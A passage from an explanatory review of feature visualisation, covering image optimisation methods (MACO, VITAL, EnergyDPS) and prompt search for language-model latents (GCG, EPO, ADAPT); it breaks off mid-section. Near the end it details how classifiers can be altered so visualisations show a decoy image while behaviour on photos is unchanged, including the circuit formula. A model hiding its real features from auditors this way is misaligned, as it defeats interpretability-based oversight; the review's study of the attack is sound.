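People recognise objects mainly by phase, so the optimiser can still draw shapes by changing the phase. MACO has no λ to tune and needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

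Other classifiers recognised MACO's images much more often than images made with the Fourier method. For instance, a small ConvNeXt network gave the intended class to 96% of the MACO images made for FlexiViT, against 52% of the Fourier ones. People who saw MACO's images were also better at predicting which pictures would activate a class unit.

MACO gives every image the spectrum of the average photo, so the image for a unit that detects fine mesh has no more fine detail than the image for one that detects clear sky. The sky detector can't get a plain blue image, because every wave has to be present at its average strength. Fel and colleagues therefore add a transparency mask, which hides the regions where the gradient was weak throughout the run. *Feature Accentuation* tested MACO with a photo as the starting image and that photo's own magnitudes, and still found the results slightly noisier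 and lower in contrast than those from the Fourier method.

Fel and colleagues also warn that a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation. An image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature. If a classifier had learned to recognise a class by the fine grain of one camera, MACO could easily hide the grain.

### VITAL matches real images instead of maximising

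Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, stop maximising the target altogether. They look for an image that produces a similar spread of activations to a set of real images:

1. Choose reference images. For a class, these are random photos of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of photos that activate it most.
2. Record the activations of each channel in a few layers for the reference images.
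3. Do the same for the image under construction. Sort both lists by size, and pair the largest value with the largest, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Change the image to reduce the squared differences within the pairs.

Suppose a channel has the activations (0, 5, 1, 0) in a reference image and (2, 3, 1, 7) in the new one. The objective compares the two lists after sorting them, so the 7 should fall to 5, the 3 to 1, and the other two to 0. The strongest activation can stay in the same position, because sorting ignores position. An image covered with copies of one pattern has too many high activations, so this objective discourages the repetition typical of channel images.

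But the basic version of this objective doesn't include the class score. If every photo labelled "dumbbell" includes an arm, the image will tend to include one too, whether or not arms raise the score. The dumbbell images in *Inceptionism* were better evidence of what raises the score, because the optimiser was raising it directly.

For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by multiplying each activation by its relevance to the target, as estimated by an attribution method. Grass may activate many channels in photos of birds, but if it contributes nothing to a unit that detects beaks, those activations get a weight close to zero. The picture then depends on the attribution method as well as on the reference images. It also depends on two of the older penalties, one on large pixel values and one on differences between neighbouring pixels, which Görgün and colleagues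 keep to remove small artefacts.

### Image generators

Penalties on pixels only make an image locally natural. Nguyen and colleagues point out that images optimised for "bell pepper" often contain pieces of pepper scattered about instead of one whole pepper. Their remedy is a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers, the code, into a picture. It had learned to rebuild ImageNet photos from 4,096 of a classifier's activations. The optimiser changes the code h instead of the pixels:

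h* = argmax over h of [ s(G(h)) − R(h) ]

A small change to the code alters many pixels together, so whole objects can appear, with natural colours. But every result is limited to images G can produce, and G has learned which things tend to appear together. Using such a generator, the researchers reported that a unit for television screens also responds to people on television. They count this as extra evidence about the unit, and they may be right, but a generator trained on photos could have added the people even if the unit doesn't respond to them. Covering the people in real photos of televisions and measuring the change in the unit's response would show which explanation is correct.

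The network being visualised still controls part of the image. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photos with their colour channels swapped, the images optimised for it had swapped colours too. In another experiment, they optimised images to make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The images showed branches and trees but no birds, although the generator's ImageNet training photos include many birds. They then erased the bird from a real photo, and the captioning network still described a bird. In this case the prior didn't add the bird that the network ignored, and the test with a real photo confirmed that the network was ignoring it.

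More recent methods use a diffusion model that generates images from text. *Diffexplainer* (2024) optimises a soft prompt, a set of numbers that stand in for words, until the image activates the target. *DEXTER* (2025) restricts the prompt to actual words. The image includes whatever the diffusion model associates with the prompt, and it can include only what some prompt would produce.

### Readable or faithful

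*Feature Visualization* places all these remedies on a spectrum from no prior at all to a search through real photos. With a weak prior, nearly all the details come from the network, but the image may be unreadable to a person and have little to do with how the network behaves on photos. A strong prior makes the image realistic, but the image may then show correlations that the prior learned and that do not affect the target.

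Looking at the image doesn't resolve this dilemma, because a mistake from a strong prior looks just as natural as a correct detail. The activation doesn't resolve it either. With all of MACO's components, its images for FlexiViT reached a logit of about 5. Removing the mask, crops and noise raised the logit to 11.7 but made the images less natural.

### The most probable image and a typical one

Nguyen and colleagues had already described activation maximisation in terms of probability. In their account, each step moves the image towards a higher response and higher probability, and adds a little random noise. Most methods leave out the noise, so they converge on a single image, while a method with noise keeps moving among probable images.

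The analysis by Zhou and colleagues turns on this difference. Regularised optimisation looks for the image with the highest value of s(x) − λR(x). Since the exponential function preserves order, the same image also has the highest value of

π(x) ∝ exp( s(x) − λR(x) ) = exp( s(x) ) · exp( −λR(x) )

If π is a probability distribution over images, optimisation returns its most probable image. The factor exp(−λR(x)) is then an assumption about how common each image is before the target is considered. For most penalties this assumption is poor. For example, if R measures differences between neighbouring pixels, the assumption implies that the most common images are a single uniform colour.

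Even a perfect R would leave a problem, because the most probable point of a distribution can be very different from a typical draw. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. That sequence practically never occurs, and a typical one has about 600 heads.

Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions. The distribution peaks at zero, but most draws lie about √d away. The probability of a draw within half that distance is at most exp(−9d/64), which is less than one in 10⁶¹ for d = 1,000. Images have far more dimensions, but they don't follow a bell curve, so the proof shows only that an optimised image can be extremely untypical.

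The alternative is to draw images at random from the distribution described earlier,

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( βs(x) )

Compared with π, the distribution of natural images p replaces the hand-written penalty, β sets the weight of the target, and drawing at random replaces looking for the maximum. The procedure, which Zhou and colleagues call EnergyDPS, uses the diffusion model in place of p:

1. Start from pure noise.
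2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image x̂₀ behind the current noisy one.
3. Take the model's usual step towards less noise, which also adds some fresh randomness.
4. Add a small multiple of β times the gradient of s(x̂₀), which moves the image towards a higher activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

This only approximates q. Sampling from q exactly would require knowing how it differs from p at every noise level, which nobody can calculate. In the experiments, step 4 is also switched off whenever the activation exceeds a cap, which isn't part of the formula.

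Their images for one feature at low activations contain green surfaces and line markings, as on a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At higher activations, all the images contain a tennis ball, while the surroundings vary more. A single image at the maximum would suggest that the feature detects balls and would leave out the court.

### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. They trained a transcoder, a variant of a sparse autoencoder, on one of its middle layers and randomly selected 100 features with high activations. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer, tuning all three to reach similar activations, which averaged between 15 and 17.

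Four human raters and two language models evaluated a grid of four images for each feature and method, without being told which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was, from 1 (no visible shared concept) to 4 (a very clear one).

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
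| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Human mean, as reported | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest score, which is the best evidence in its favour. The size of its advantage is much less certain, because its lead over MACO ranges from 0.13 for the first rater to 2.55 for the third. The reported means also don't match the individual scores. They put MACO slightly below DiffExplainer, but the individual scores average 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS.

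It is also unclear whether the MACO baseline is the real MACO. The preprint cites Fel and colleagues, whose method optimises phases, but it expands the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describes a method that optimises pixels directly. If Zhou and colleagues ran the method they describe, the comparison provides little evidence about fixed magnitudes.

DiffExplainer's low scores fit their argument about prompts. A method that only chooses a prompt can reach only the image distributions that some prompt produces. If none of these is close to q, the method must move further from natural images to reach the same average activation. *DEXTER*, which is limited to real words, did worse still on the one feature for which they show its result, reaching an activation of only 1.4 while the other methods reached about 15. Class outputs suit methods that choose prompts better,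 because classes have names.

The raters judged whether the images shared a clear concept, but not whether that concept activated the feature, and a clear image can be misleading. The similar activations partly guard against this, but the noise shows that an image can activate a unit strongly without helping a person see what the unit detects.

All the results come from one model. On a later layer, EnergyDPS was well ahead of MACO on one of two automatic measures of image quality but almost level with it on the other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior built from natural images may miss evidence that is relevant to the model but doesn't look natural. If a feature responds to high-frequency patterns as well as to wings, their method will tend to show wings.

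They also used EnergyDPS to compare 100 random neurons with 100 random transcoder features. GPT-5.4 rated the images' clarity, averaging 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features. Because both sets used the same prior, the difference is some evidence that transcoder features make clearer targets than neurons, although it comes from a single automated judge that rated clarity and didn't have to predict anything.

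### The same activation with a different subject

One experiment shows how little a high activation settles about the picture. Zhou and colleagues added a second objective, f(x), which measures how well the image matches a text according to CLIP, a model that compares images with captions. They sampled from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( βs(x) + ηf(x) )

where η sets the weight of the text. The text described a great white shark swimming in clear blue water. They compared four images in which the match with the text rose from 4 to 41. The subject of the picture changed a great deal, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When they used similarity to a particular photo as the second objective, the images came to resemble that photo, again at roughly the same activation.

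They present this as a warning against adding outside objectives when the aim is to understand an internal feature. The same reasoning applies to their own prior. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

log q(x) = log p(x) + βs(x) + ηf(x) + constant

so the prior and the text enter in the same way, as terms added to the feature's score. If the text can change the subject without lowering the activation, then so, in principle, can p.

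Zhou and colleagues tested another prior by replacing the diffusion model trained on ImageNet with one trained only on 70,000 photos of faces. One of the two quality scores fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation and that people should interpret the images relative to the prior. The scores measure only how good the images look, not how often the faces-only prior changed what a feature seemed to be about.

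The feature does influence the images. For one feature, the researchers measured the distance between sets of images with and without guidance. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart, while guidance to an average activation of about 16 raised the distance to 65. A researcher can therefore learn something from how the images change when she adds the target to a fixed prior, but it is much harder to tell which parts of a single image came from the target.

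### Tuning until the images look meaningful

People choose the prior and its settings, usually by looking at the results. Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project, criticises this practice, arguing that researchers in effect also optimise for intelligibility, although it appears in no formula. While the algorithm adjusts pixels to raise the objective, the researchers adjust the objective, the penalties and the transformations, and keep the changes that make the images more intelligible to them.

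The article compares this with a scientist who tries different analyses of the same data until one gives a significant result. Such exploration is good for finding hypotheses, but it can't test them. If researchers discard every setting that gives unreadable images, the remaining images are poor evidence that networks learn features people can understand. The article also objects to dismissing high-frequency patterns as noise. Nobody has proved that natural images lack them, so classifiers may be using them on real photos.

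EnergyDPS also has settings of this kind. Its score for a feature weights the highest activation at any position by 0.3 and the average over all positions by 0.7. Zhou and colleagues say they use this mixture partly because it helps to suppress repetitive textures. That is sensible if the textures are artefacts, but some features may detect repetitive textures.

The criticism is right about what a single attractive image can show, but it applies less to comparisons between targets. The GoogLeNet catalogue used much the same kind of prior for hundreds of channels, yet its images differ greatly between channels, so the prior can explain why they look tidy but not why they differ. Most images for the last layer still made no sense, so the tuning didn't make everything look meaningful.

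A researcher can also keep the target and change the prior. If stripes appear with a smoothness penalty, with MACO and with a generator, they probably come from the target. An arm that appears only with the generator is less likely to. This check can't show whether a unit relies on fine patterns, because all three priors suppress them. To test for that, the researcher could filter fine patterns out of real photos and measure how far the unit's activation falls.

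To answer the criticism fully, she would have to fix the settings in advance, write down what the images suggest about units she hasn't looked at, and test those claims on other inputs. Cammarata and colleagues met the last condition in their study of curve detectors by also testing the units on curves they had drawn themselves. The drawings weren't optimised, so tuned priors can't explain the units' strong responses to them.

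## Targeting features of language models with text

A language model, a network that predicts how a text continues, also has neurons, directions and SAE latents, any of which a researcher can target. The objective can stay the same, for instance the activation of one latent. But the input is now a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the procedure that optimises images doesn't work on it directly.

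### Why text has no small steps

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, whereas there is nothing between the words "green" and "red".

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a gradient can change those numbers smoothly. But the optimised embedding may not be close to that of any real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can lose most of the activation.

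A compromise is to start with a mixture of tokens at each position and gradually narrow it to one. Each position holds an average of token embeddings, weighted by softmax(w/T). The optimiser adjusts the scores w while the temperature T falls. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but at T = 0.1 the first token has more than 99.99% of the weight. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) applied a version of this method, called Gumbel-softmax, to a model named Imaginet. The resulting short phrases activated neurons more than phrases found by a simple search through a text collection.

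On BERT, a larger language model from Google, the method was unreliable. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten sentences that activated the neuron most in a large collection, and often couldn't recover the starting activation. In one run, "hands" was the best word for one position, but its weight in the mixture was already very low. As the temperature fell, the procedure was left with three word fragments that hardly activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the optimisation had no gradient to follow towards "for".

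Feature inversion for text, which matches the activations of a whole layer, worked better than targeting a single neuron. Bäuerle and Wexler recovered sentences more completely from early layers than from late ones, where "duties" could come back as "interests". One likely reason inversion worked better is that it sets a target value for every unit at every position, so the gradient carries much more information than it does for one neuron that ignores most words.

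### Ranking swaps and extending prompts

Later methods replace whole tokens. Testing every replacement would be slow, because a prompt of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 500,000 single swaps, each needing its own run through the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) estimates the effects of all these swaps together. It was designed to find small changes that fool a text classifier, but the estimate works for any differentiable objective.

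The method writes each token as a list with one entry for every item in the vocabulary, 1 for the token itself and 0 for the rest. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the same result as looking the token up, and multiplication has a gradient. The derivatives therefore cover every token that could stand at a position, including those that aren't in the prompt. The estimated effect of replacing token v with token u at position t is

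Δs ≈ ∂s/∂x(t,u) − ∂s/∂x(t,v)

where x(t,u) is the entry for token u at position t. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes, this takes one backward pass instead of a forward pass for every possible swap.

The estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly as the embedding moves away from the current token, but a swap changes the embedding by a large amount, so the estimate can be inaccurate. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, the current token is at 0, and the activation for an embedding e is e(4 − e). The slope at 0 is 4. For a token at 1, the estimated gain is 4 and the true gain is 3. For a token at 4, the estimated gain is 16 and the true gain is 0.

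Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, therefore uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Start from a random prompt and estimate the effect of every swap.
2. For each position, keep the few hundred tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make a batch of candidate prompts, each with one token replaced from the shortlist.
4. Run the candidates through the model, keep the best one, and repeat.

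Beam search needs no gradient. BEAST (Sadasivan et al., 2024) keeps a set of promising prompts, extends each with likely next tokens from the model's own predictions, and retains the highest-scoring results. This is fast, but the search can't change earlier tokens.

### Activation against fluency

GCG usually produces gibberish, a mixture of languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a prior, as people do for images. Their objective for a prompt t is

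s(t) − λH(t), with H(t) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before it)

The cross-entropy H measures how improbable the text is under a language model. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for improbable text.

Thompson and colleagues found that the best λ varies a lot between targets, so their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it swaps tokens to make new candidates and keeps the best one for each λ. The final prompts range from fluent ones with modest activations to garbled ones with high activations, and the user chooses among them afterwards.

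They tried it on Pythia-12B, an open language model, with 12-token prompts. One neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases about examples, including "so for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responded to the misspelling "exmaple" and to combinations hardly anybody would write, such as "ie example, if". Many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below 5, so this description fits only its strong responses.

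The optimised prompts activated this neuron more strongly than the top dataset examples from 500 million tokens of text, even at the same level of fluency. This advantage did not hold for random directions in the model, where a search through 100 million tokens did slightly better than EPO when Thompson and colleagues limited EPO to reasonably fluent prompts.

The search also gets stuck easily. Across 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A typical obstacle is a word made of two tokens. Changing either token alone breaks the word and makes the text less fluent, so the search may never reach a better word that requires changing both. EPO therefore restarts every 30 rounds from a single surviving prompt.

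A prompt is easier to check than an image because it is made of separate tokens. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 alternatives to the token at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. If every alternative to a token lowers the activation sharply, that token matters. If none does, the token may be there only because the fluency term favoured it.

### How ADAPT combines the searches

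In the February 2026 preprint *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins combine beam search with token swaps. They tested their method on SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, reading each latent's activation at the last token of the prompt.

ADAPT starts with a beam search because GCG depends heavily on its starting prompt. The beam search inserts tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as adding them at the end. If it only added them at the end, then for a latent that responds only to the word "foo", it would add "foo" again and again to keep it in last place. It might do better to keep one "foo" and improve the words before it.

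The main loop then runs for 25 rounds on prompts of about ten tokens. Each round uses one of two kinds of swap, chosen at random with equal probability. One takes replacements from the gradient shortlist, as GCG does, and the other takes tokens to which the model assigns high probability at that position.

The prompts belong to three groups that never mix. Each group keeps two places for its best prompts. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, up to a limit per group. Without this separation, minor variants of one early success could fill all the places. Separate groups also give the researcher several independent prompts for the same latent, much as the diversity term gives her several images.

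ADAPT includes a fluency penalty, but its weight starts low and rises during the run, so the penalty has little effect on the early search. The user can also exempt prompts that are already fluent enough.

### What the comparison measured

Cardoso and colleagues chose 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers spread through the model. They selected latents that varied in how often they were active, how many different tokens activated them, and whether they responded to one token or a whole passage. For each latent, they divided its activation on the optimised prompt by its highest activation on any dataset example, so a ratio above 1 means the prompt activated the latent more strongly than anything in the dataset.

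ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. Its average ratio matched or exceeded the others' in every layer. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which supports combining gradients with beam search.

A further test on 50 latents shows why the gradient isn't enough. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates at a position, those near the top of the ranking improved the activation barely more often than those near the bottom. The top-ranked tokens still accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the estimate is noisy but occasionally very useful. The model's suggested swaps also included many improvements that the gradient had ranked poorly, often involving punctuation and formatting tokens.

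The results also depend on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the strongest dataset example's activation. This is a reason to run any of these methods more than once before concluding that a latent responds to nothing recognisable.

Which of the older methods, GCG or EPO, ranks higher depends on whether fluency counts. In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison of raw activations, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 205 latents but accepted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, roughly the range of human writing. EPO then won on 92.4% of the latents, because most of GCG's prompts fell outside that range. The implementations also differed. Cardoso and colleagues took the best of six independent GCG prompts, while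 much of their EPO search went into variants of one prompt.

Graham and colleagues also found a case in which optimisation corrected a latent's misleading automatic description. They gave the language model GPT-4o this description and the latent's top dataset examples, and asked it to write a prompt that would activate the latent, but the prompt worked poorly. EPO, which used only the latent's activation and the fluency term, showed that the latent mostly responds to the number "1".

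### Whether fluent prompts are easier to understand

A fluency penalty could help the search avoid dead ends, or it could make the result readable. Cardoso and colleagues tested both possibilities by adding the penalty to GCG. Raising the penalty's weight, λ, from 0.3 to 9 lowered the activations on a set of 50 mostly difficult latents, so the penalty hindered the search.

Three human raters, one of them an author of the preprint, scored the readability of prompts for 60 latents, the same 50 as before plus ten for which the optimised prompt had beaten the dataset. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by the researchers, the top dataset examples, and three prompts in random order, one each from GCG, GCG with a penalty of λ = 1, and ADAPT. Scores ranged from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). The raters' agreement was 0.65, where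 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The fluency penalty did not significantly change the scores. Prompts that produced higher activation tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain GCG. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly better than both other sets.

This seems to contradict the experience with images, where optimisation without a prior produces noise. The difference may be that the vocabulary acts as a partial prior. GCG can produce nonsense, but only out of real tokens. Unlike a pixel, a single token can have meaning of its own, so a person who sees "magnet" among nine meaningless fragments can still guess what the latent is about.

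The study doesn't establish how useful the prompts are for finding out what an unknown latent does. The raters had read the explanation before scoring, and recognising a known pattern is much easier than discovering one. The top score also required a match with the dataset examples, so a prompt that revealed something the examples had missed couldn't receive it. The correlation doesn't show that raising the activation makes a prompt clearer, because some latents may be both easier to activate and easier to understand. The penalty test used only one weight, on GCG, and provides little evidence about the late penalty in ADAPT.

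### Two latents in one prompt

A researcher can also ask for a text that activates two latents together. Adding their activations has the weakness it has for images, since one latent can supply the whole sum. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, tried the sum, the smaller value and the larger value before settling on an L0.1 norm, which Cardoso and colleagues adopted. For activations a and b it is

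(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

| Activations | Sum | L0.1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | about 3,260 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 |

The norm strongly favours balance, but unlike the smaller value it still rewards any increase in either latent.

Shabalin and colleagues looked for prompts that would activate two latents of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, at the same time. One latent responds to text about legalisation and the other to Wonder Woman. They first spent a few minutes trying to write a prompt by hand. Their prompt ended in "Wonder-weed", but the Wonder Woman latent was active on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent on "weed", so the two were never active on the same token. An automated search found prompts with high activations for both, though lower than each latent could reach alone, and only when the fluency penalty was very weak.

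Some pairs of latents are impossible to satisfy because both must respond at the same token. If one latent responds only to "bit" and another only to "syn", no prompt can satisfy both, because each position holds one token. An image can satisfy both of its targets when the objective averages over positions, since it can show one pattern on the left and another on the right. A researcher could relax the requirement for text too, by taking each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. "Wonder-weed" would then count as a success, but it would show only that the two subjects fit into one sentence.

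Cardoso and colleagues had success with pairs in which one latent responds to a particular token and the other to a broad context. For a latent about Marvel films and one for words like "bit" and "little", ADAPT produced a prompt that mentions the Avengers and ends in "bits". They also combined two broad latents, the one about Marvel films and one about magnets. The resulting prompt is partly gibberish, but it contains the words "Stark magnet", which are enough to identify both subjects, since Tony Stark is the hero of the Iron Man films.

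The preprint gives only three such prompts and doesn't report how many pairs failed. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the two latents may be incompatible or the search may have got stuck. Retrying the pair from other starting prompts would help distinguish these cases, as would looking for real text in which both latents are active on the same token.

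## Whether the image answers the question that was asked

A successful search can also be hard to interpret. A high activation shows that the optimiser found an input the target responds to, but the same input may activate many other parts of the network just as strongly. It may also drive the target in a way that no photo does. Even an image that avoids both problems is of little use if people can't use it to predict how the target will respond to other inputs.

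Researchers have tested for these three properties separately. Measuring specificity, which is how much more an image drives its target than it drives other parts of the network, takes only a few extra measurements. Researchers have to compare the image with photos to find out whether it reflects how the target treats natural images. They also have to ask people to predict the target's behaviour from the image to find out whether they can.

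### Specificity in a model of the visual cortex

Erhan and colleagues checked specificity in 2009 by feeding each unit's pattern back into their small network. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) did much the same with a model of the human brain. Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts the activity that fMRI would record at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface while a person watches a video. It gets its input from V-JEPA 2, a large video model. Bladon and Bent froze both networks and optimised still images for seven visual regions of 38 to 523 points each.

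A brain region is a convenient target because neuroscientists know roughly what it responds to. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responds most strongly to small edges at particular orientations. V2, V3 and V4 respond to progressively larger and more complex patterns, MT to motion, the fusiform face area (FFA) to faces, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) to scenes and buildings.

The obvious objective is the average predicted activation of the region. This tended to produce images that drove many regions at once. The model's predictions for neighbouring regions rise and fall together, so a pattern that raises all of them also raises the target, and the objective gives no reason to look for a pattern that raises the target alone. Bladon and Bent therefore subtracted the average over the rest of the cortex:

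J(x) = (mean over the target region) − (mean over all other points)

The objective also includes a small penalty on the strength of the waves that make up the image. Suppose image A raises the target to 0.40 and everything else to 0.30, while image B raises the target to 0.30 and everything else to 0.05. Maximising the target alone selects A. Subtracting the value for everything else gives A a score of 0.10 and B a score of 0.25, so B is selected instead.

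For each region, they ran the optimisation from five random starts, took the image with the highest target activation, and recorded the predictions for all seven regions. The predictions are roughly standardised, so zero is a region's usual level. The last column below gives the target's lead over the most active of the other six regions.

| Image for | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | MT | FFA | PPA | Lead |
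|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.155 | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.448 | −0.102 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| V2 | 0.158 | 0.138 | 0.119 | 0.126 | −0.320 | −0.029 | 0.023 | −0.020 |
| V3 | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.179 | 0.251 | 0.000 | 0.123 | 0.032 | −0.072 |
| V4 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.128 | 0.292 | −0.015 | 0.144 | 0.073 | 0.148 |
| MT | −0.076 | −0.045 | 0.040 | 0.144 | 0.490 | 0.152 | 0.068 | 0.338 |
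| FFA | −0.084 | −0.047 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.189 | 0.339 | −0.147 | 0.150 |
| PPA | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.132 | −0.299 | −0.125 | 0.266 | 0.134 |

Five of the seven images drive their own region more strongly than any other. The exceptions are V3, whose image drives V4 more strongly (0.251 against 0.179), and V2, whose image drives V1 more strongly (0.158 against 0.138). Bladon and Bent name only V3 as an exception, and mention the 0.158 as a sign that the early regions overlap.

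The objective may partly explain why images for V3 also drive V4. V4 has 180 of the 20,000 points, so it makes up less than 1% of the average that the objective subtracts, and driving V4 barely lowers the score of an image for V3. Subtracting the average discourages images that drive the whole cortex, but hardly discourages images that drive the target and one small neighbour. To separate two neighbours, a researcher has to name both in the objective.

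Bladon and Bent tried this for the FFA by subtracting only V4 and MT, with a lower weight. MT's activation fell from 0.19 to 0.05 and V4's from 0.12 to 0.11, but the FFA's activation also fell, from 0.339 to 0.289. They don't report figures for plain maximisation, so it is unclear how much either kind of subtraction improves on it.

They also measure specificity as a ratio, dividing the target's activation by the average of the other regions. This ratio can be very misleading when some predictions are negative. For the FFA image in the table, the other six values nearly cancel out and average 0.006, so the ratio is about 55. A slightly lower value for MT could make it far larger or negative. The difference between the target's activation and the next-highest region's is less impressive but more stable.

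The images mostly match textbook descriptions of the regions. They go from fine edges for V1 to larger curves for V4, and the FFA images contain eyes, noses and jaws. These faces can't have come from an image generator trained on photos, because none was used. The MT images show streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, although a still image contains no motion. The PPA images are parallel lines that don't look much like places, and Bladon and Bent don't interpret them further. All these descriptions come from people who knew which region each image was for.

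### An image that beats a photo

The FFA image reached 0.339. A portrait photo reached 0.080, a line drawing of a face 0.039, and random noise −0.020. An optimised input that activates its target more than natural inputs do is called a super-stimulus, and this one drives the modelled region about four times as hard as the photo. (There was only one photo, so the factor of four is a rough guide.)

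One would expect an optimiser that works properly to produce a super-stimulus, but the extra activation may come from something other than a better face. Bladon and Bent's greyscale image had an activation of 0.339. When they allowed colour, the activation was almost the same, 0.343, but the image had a pink and teal tint and a fine texture over the face. They think this texture accounts for part of the activation. Two images can therefore have the same activation even if the face contributes more of it in one than in the other.

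They also found that the image with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. Their published grid has five images for each region, one per random start, but they replaced one of the FFA images with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced. They disclose this and recommend choosing representative images by eye, which is reasonable for an illustration. But the replacement is very weak evidence that the procedure finds faces, because somebody picked it for looking like one, so the evidence has to come mainly from the other four images.

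Bladon and Bent did not measure any brain responses, and they leave the comparison with real scans to future work. The figure of 0.339 is TRIBE v2's prediction for an image quite unlike the videos it was trained on, and the real FFA might respond less to that image than to the portrait. When researchers altered natural images to shift the activity of real neurons, as described earlier, the shift was smaller than their model had predicted. Bladon and Bent's images test only the model, but they are good evidence that it has learned some of what distinguishes one visual region from another.

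### Networks altered to show a false image

Optimised images differ from photos, and someone can exploit the difference to mislead a researcher. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered image classifiers so that units responded to photos as before, but optimising an image for those units produced an unrelated picture.

Their main method is a small circuit. F is the original unit, and D is a decoy that responds to any pattern the attacker likes. E is a detector that outputs 0 for a photo and 1 for the kind of image that turns up during optimisation. The manipulated unit A combines them, in outline, as

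A = ReLU( F − kE ) + ReLU( D − k(1 − E) )

where k is a very large number. Take k = 1,000, F = 5 and D = 80. For a photo, E is 0, so the terms are ReLU(5) and ReLU(80 − 1,000), and A outputs 5, just as F would. During optimisation E is 1, the terms become ReLU(5 − 1,000) and ReLU(80), and A outputs 80. The gradient then comes from the decoy alone.

The detector was right on 99.49% of images it hadn't seen. With a suitable decoy, the optimised image for A was the Mona Lisa. In another test, Geirhos and colleagues applied the circuit to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, so that the optimised image for every class unit was that of a class 100 places away in the list. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

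Their other method needs no detector. It adds a term to each unit that stays at zero until the response exceeds anything that photos produce. Optimised images are super-stimuli that push the response well beyond that level, so the attacker can use the term to hide a false pattern that only an optimiser reaches. With this term added, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 had nearly the same optimised image, and the network's accuracy on photos didn't change.

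Choosing the target exactly doesn't protect against this. The researcher aimed at unit A, and the picture correctly answers the question "What input activates this unit strongly?" It misleads only someone who takes it as an answer to "What in a photo activates this unit?" Dataset examples would expose the trick, because the unit still responds to photos as it did originally. An auditor of somebody else's network should therefore look at both the optimised image and dataset examples, and be suspicious if they have nothing in common.

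### The same doubt about ordinary networks

Ordinary networks have no deliberately built decoy, but optimised images might still activate a unit through different earlier units than photos do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unaltered Inception-V1. They used the class units in the last layer because everyone agrees on what those units are for. If an optimised image for "crocodile" works the same way as a photo of a crocodile, the two should activate similar units in the earlier layers.

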